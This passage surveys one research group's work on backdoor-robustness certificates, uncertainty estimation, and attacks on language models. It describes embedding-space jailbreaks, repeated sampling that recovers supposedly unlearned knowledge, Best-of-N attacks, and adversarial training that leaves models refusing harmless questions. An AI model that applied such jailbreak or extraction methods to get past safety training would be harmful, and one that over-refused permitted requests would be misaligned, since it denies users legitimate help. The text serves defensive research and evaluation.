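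The filling-in assumes that linked nodes are alike, so it does not suit graphs where they usually differ. The method also uses the nodes' features to assign labels and links to parts, so it assumes that the attacker does not change the features. The version for labels scales to ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,000 papers, but predicting links on a graph of that size takes too much computation.

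A *backdoor* attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker alters some training data so that a small later change to an input, the trigger, produces the wrong label. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes in one certificate. It relies on differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the output of a random procedure can depend on a few records. The basic measure is δ(ε), the largest amount of probability that an attacker can shift beyond a factor of e^ε. For a vote among N networks, with R altered training examples and random noise added to the test input, the combined value is

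δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε)

where δ_test(ε) is the value for changes to the test input alone. With 100 networks and ten altered examples, at most a tenth of the networks are compromised, and the other nine tenths face only the trigger. The experiments used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, not graphs. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, developed a related framework at Northeastern University. It sets separate limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the size of the trigger.

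### Uncertainty on graphs

A certified prediction can still be wrong, so it also helps to know when a model's predictions are unreliable. Researchers distinguish *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from too little relevant data, from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is inherent in the subject. Watching many tosses of a coin reduces the epistemic uncertainty about whether it is fair, but if it is, the aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss remains.

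Links between nodes make epistemic uncertainty harder to estimate, because a node can be unusual in several ways. Its own features may be strange, it may fit badly with its neighbours, or it may belong to a cluster unlike anything in the training data. Averaging over neighbours can hide a single odd node, but an estimate based on each node alone can miss an odd cluster.

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, combined these views in an estimator called GEBM, which works on a trained GNN without further training. It first runs the network with all links removed and turns each node's class scores s into a single number, the *energy*:

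E = −log Σ exp(s_y)

A node's energy is low when at least one class has a high score, which suggests that the node resembles the training data. GEBM computes the energy in three ways, using the node alone, spreading the class scores along the links first, or spreading the energies themselves. The last two can give different results when neighbours disagree. Suppose there are two classes and a node's two neighbours have scores of (5, 0) and (0, 5). Each neighbour has an energy of about −5, so averaging the energies gives about −5 and suggests confidence. Averaging the scores first gives (2.5, 2.5) and a higher energy of about −3.2, which reflects the disagreement. GEBM then combines the three results in a way that favours the highest, so one high energy can be enough to mark a node as uncertain.

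The scores alone are not enough, because networks of this type can become extremely confident about inputs far from their training data. Fuchsgruber and colleagues therefore added a term that raises the energy as a node's internal representation moves away from those of the training nodes. In their tests, GEBM was best at separating familiar nodes from unfamiliar ones on six of seven types of anomaly, and it had the best average rank on every dataset. Like the method for filling in missing labels, GEBM assumes that linked nodes tend to be alike.

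Unusual data is easier to detect than data designed to look normal. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates withstand attacks. They studied models that predict a *Dirichlet distribution*, which represents both how likely each class is and how much evidence there is for it. Such a model can distinguish a 50% prediction based on two examples from one based on two hundred. After standard training, the models were not robust on any of the three uncertainty tasks tested. Attacks could make them confident about unfamiliar data and unsure about familiar data. Uncertainty estimates therefore need to be tested separately against attacks before anyone relies on them as warnings.

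### Questions with several right answers

Language models still lack useful certificates, and their uncertainty is also difficult to estimate. A common method is to ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they vary. This works for questions with one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. But if someone asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, several answers are reasonable, so even a well-informed model's answers should vary.

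Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, made this precise by splitting the total uncertainty into two parts:

total = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Here p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. H(p*), the aleatoric part, measures how spread out the true answers are, and KL(p* ‖ p), the epistemic part, measures how far p is from p*. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if both answers are equally right, and log 2, or about 0.69, if only one is right. Since p is the same in both cases, the epistemic uncertainty can't be calculated from p alone.

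To test this in practice, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions and estimated the true answer distributions from how often the relevant facts appear together in text. For example, for a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", they counted 32 cases for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen. Existing methods did little better than chance at estimating epistemic uncertainty on these questions. Comparing several models did not solve the problem either, since models can disagree and still match the true distribution on average.

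The counts are only a rough guide to the truth because they measure how often people write about an answer, not how often it is right. A model that always named heat would score badly even though its answer is correct. The result therefore applies most directly where the whole range of answers matters, such as when a doctor is choosing between treatments.

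## 2023 to 2026: language models, from embedding-space attacks to the measurement of safety

Since 2023, members of Günnemann's group have also studied attacks on language models. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is an attack that gets an answer anyway. Most jailbreaks change the wording of a request, because users of a hosted service such as ChatGPT can send it only text. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and change its internal computations.

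### Attacks on embeddings

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one by a list of numbers, its *embedding*. An *embedding-space attack* alters these numbers directly, without changing the model's weights. The altered numbers need not correspond to any text a person could type. Because they can be adjusted by tiny amounts, searching for an attack is much faster than it is with text, where the attacker has to choose among thousands of separate tokens.

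Leo Schwinn, a member of the group, sketched this threat with Günnemann and two others in a 2023 workshop paper. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues tested it in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) on four open models from 2023: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. When they built a separate attack for each harmful request, at least 99% of the requests got an answer at some point. They counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so nonsense could count. But a separate classifier rated answers from three of the four models as significantly more toxic under attack.

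The attacks left the weights unchanged, so any knowledge they extracted must already have been in the weights. Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but does not remove that knowledge. A company that hosts a model can add filters around it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters. Removing the knowledge would be a stronger protection, if it worked.

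### Testing whether a model has forgotten

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding-space attacks to test whether the knowledge was gone. They first tested a published version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books with short answers, so that a program could check each response for the right keyword.

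| Model and test | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, asked 100 times | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding-space attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack and repeated asking | 38.2% |

In the last three rows, a question counts as answered if the right answer appeared at least once. This is why the last figure can be higher than that of the original model, which had only one try per question.

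An attack that can change the embeddings without limit might put the answer into the model instead of drawing it out. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also built an attack using a quarter of the questions and tested it on the others, whose answers it could not have contained. It still reached 28.6%. Some of the correct answers may still have been lucky guesses, which are more likely with many tries at a short answer. Running the same tests on a model that had never seen the books would show how many were guesses.

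The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. A model can know these facts only from the training that the researchers give it, so the researchers know exactly what it has to forget. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. The unlearned models scored 0.26 to 0.28 on ordinary questions, depending on the unlearning method, and attacks raised this to between 0.49 and 0.54. The attacks brought the answers closer to the original wording, but the scores don't measure how many answers were right, because a sentence can share half its words with the correct one and still give the wrong birthplace.

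Asking 100 times worked almost as well as the attack on the Harry Potter questions, and it needs no access to the weights. Researchers usually test a model on one answer, built by taking the most likely token at each step. Chatbots normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. If a model leaks a secret in 2% of its answers, one question will probably miss it, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent tries is

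1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) therefore proposed testing the whole distribution of answers. The method draws many answers to a question, counts the leaks and calculates an upper bound on the true leak rate, using the same kind of statistics as certificates based on random voting. If none of 100 answers leaks, the true rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If none of 1,024 leaks, it is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who asks 1,000 times still has a 95% chance of getting the secret at least once, so how low the bound must be depends on how often an attacker can ask.

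When they applied this to the Harry Potter model, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions, even though the model appeared to have forgotten everything when judged by its single most likely answers. The same problem affected refusals. Across 1,024 answers per request, the models they tested were more toxic on average than in their single most likely answers.

Scholten and colleagues also changed the unlearning process by training the model to vary its answers less when a question concerns the forgotten material. Asking the same question repeatedly then reveals little beyond the first answer. The model may still retain the knowledge, however. The bound holds only for the exact question tested, and a reworded question or an altered embedding might still bring the knowledge out.

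### Training models to withstand attacks

Embedding-space attacks are also useful for defence, because they greatly reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. R2D2, an earlier method for language models, computed attacks on text during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attacked the embeddings instead, which took at least 299 times less computation.

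The core of their method is to find weights θ that make this quantity small:

log p_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log p_θ(y | x + δ)

Here x stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, ŷ for a harmful answer and y for a refusal. The attack δ is a small change to the embeddings, chosen to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. Training then makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely, even under attack. One version also trains on ordinary conversations, since a model could otherwise do well in training by refusing everything. Another limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour.

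In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training against altered embeddings mostly helped against altered text too, which had not been obvious in advance. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained this way and 40% of the time against a comparable model trained with R2D2. One model, a version of Phi-3-mini, withstood all the attacks in the main test, but that test had only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also repeated the training on one model without the attacks and found no gain, so the robustness did not come from another part of the training, as most of it had in the early work on graphs.

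However, the models had partly learned to refuse sentences phrased as commands, because nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked politely, and polite phrasing also worked for harmful requests. Standard tests of usefulness often missed the excessive refusals because they left out the formatting that marks a conversation, which changed how the models behaved.

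*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakness by separating two sources of error, the search for the worst change near each training request and the range of requests used. Adversarial training searches thoroughly, but its requests cover only a small part of what people might write. Putting a request in the past tense or in another language can take it outside what training has covered.

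Their solution, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a *diffusion language model* to write more requests. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, a diffusion model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, so it can start from a harmful answer and produce requests that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated many requests for each harmful answer in their training data and kept the 16 most effective. They then trained on these requests with embedding-space attacks, as before.

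They also proved a bound on the remaining error. Suppose the training loss under attack never exceeds M, and the generated requests differ from real ones by ε on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions. The average loss on generated requests then differs from that on real ones by at most 2Mε. The bound supports the idea that a better diffusion model should improve the defence, but it does not certify any actual model, because nobody knows ε for natural language.

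The table compares DAT with the earlier embedding method and with MixAT, the strongest competing method, which combines attacks on text and embeddings. In the first two columns, an attack counts as successful if any of five methods works. The last two columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest benchmark that the model answers.

| | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Attack success, Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless questions answered, Llama | Harmless questions answered, Qwen |
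|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 66% | 75% |
| Embedding method | 88% | 93% | 46% | 54% |
| MixAT | 77% | 75% | 46% | 39% |
| DAT | 36% | 18% | 46% | 46% |

DAT made both models much more robust than the other methods did, but it also made them refuse more than half of the harmless questions. Llama's general knowledge scores hardly changed, while Qwen lost up to five percentage points on the benchmarks tested. Both the generated requests and the embedding attacks were necessary. When Llama was trained on the generated requests without the embedding attacks, at least one attack succeeded for 88% of the harmful requests.

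The gain may be smaller against other attacks, because the strongest attack in the test used a diffusion model to write requests, as DAT does in training. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so the percentages are less reliable than their precision implies.

### The case for simpler problems

In February 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, including Günnemann, argued in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on language models was about to repeat a decade of failed defences. Many defences for image classifiers had looked effective until someone tested them properly, much as most graph defences failed under adaptive attack in 2022.

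Schwinn and colleagues saw three causes for concern. The goals are vague, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, whereas an image of a cat has a clear label. Many tests are hard to reproduce. And researchers compete to break the best-known proprietary models, whose weights they cannot examine and which companies can change or withdraw at any time, so nobody can repeat the experiment later. Schwinn and colleagues called for splitting the problem into simpler parts with measurable outcomes, and for standard, reproducible tests. The Harry Potter questions are a good example of such a part, because it is easy to check whether a model names the right character, and if it does, the unlearning has failed.

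Simple problems may miss how people really misuse these models. A criminal can rephrase a request over a long conversation or combine several harmless answers, and a defence that does well on a narrow test may not stop either tactic. Schwinn and colleagues replied that work on simple problems complements work on realistic ones, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a field that rewards measurable progress may neglect whatever is hard to measure. A simple test can still rule out a defence, since there is little reason to trust a model with more dangerous information if it cannot withhold 55 short answers.

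Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the same month. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* argued that the problems had also become less clearly defined. A later version appeared at ICML 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Schwinn and colleagues had promised to revisit their own argument after a year, but they do not seem to have published this retrospective.

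Members of the group built shared software for testing. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve attacks and reports errors in tools that others were using. Some of these tools, for instance, produced attacks from token sequences that no typed text could create. Correcting such errors raised the measured success of one standard attack by up to 28% with the same model and requests, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a better attack or a weaker defence.

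### Who decides what is harmful

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful. Because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, researchers usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. In March 2026, Schwinn and others at TUM and in Montreal compared such judges with people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

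*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It used five attacks, counting the plain request as one. People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 upwards counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper once says 6,442, but the abstract of its ICML version also has 6,642.) When the researchers checked 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

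They then tested four widely used judges, partly on a balanced set in which half the answers were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this set, and many results were close to that. HarmBench's own judge was right about as few as 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests, and up to 58% of the larger Gemma model's. The paper reports the average accuracy of all the judges as both 57% and 53% for the same baseline. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

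These errors favour some attacks over others. Best-of-N, one of the five, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and succeeds if the judge flags a single answer. Repeated sampling helps to find rare leaks, but if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success.

The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. For example, if an attack has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is

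0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225, or 22.5%

In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction fits best when there is one flagged answer per request. If a request has five flagged answers, each with a 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful would be 76% if the errors were independent. The researchers therefore also recommended collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting the attack as a success.

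The main limit of the audit is that people labelled only answers that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these were harmless and 1,437 harmful (the paper swaps the two percentages). The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT recognised, which are very common and easy to classify. A judge that correctly classified all of 900 plain refusals and about 55 of 100 flagged answers would be about 95.5% accurate overall, but only about 55% accurate on the flagged answers. The near-chance results apply to the difficult cases that determine an attack's success rate, not to everything a model writes.

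This probably explains part of the contrast with more favourable tests. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 labelled answers from HarmBench. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 83.5% and caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing harmful answers slightly, without making them less harmful, could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Reported success rates can therefore be too low as well as too high, and multiplying by precision corrects only for false alarms.

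DAT's results also depend on StrongREJECT, so its success rates of 36% and 18% may include many false alarms. The rival methods' rates may too, and the comparison would still hold if the errors were similar across methods. Nobody has checked whether they were, because the audit did not include models trained to resist attacks, which may write unusual answers that are harder to judge.

The researchers also released a set of 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate. Average accuracy on these rose, but only to 70%. Choosing requests this way makes the results easier to trust, but it excludes harms that are hard to recognise automatically, such as subtle propaganda.
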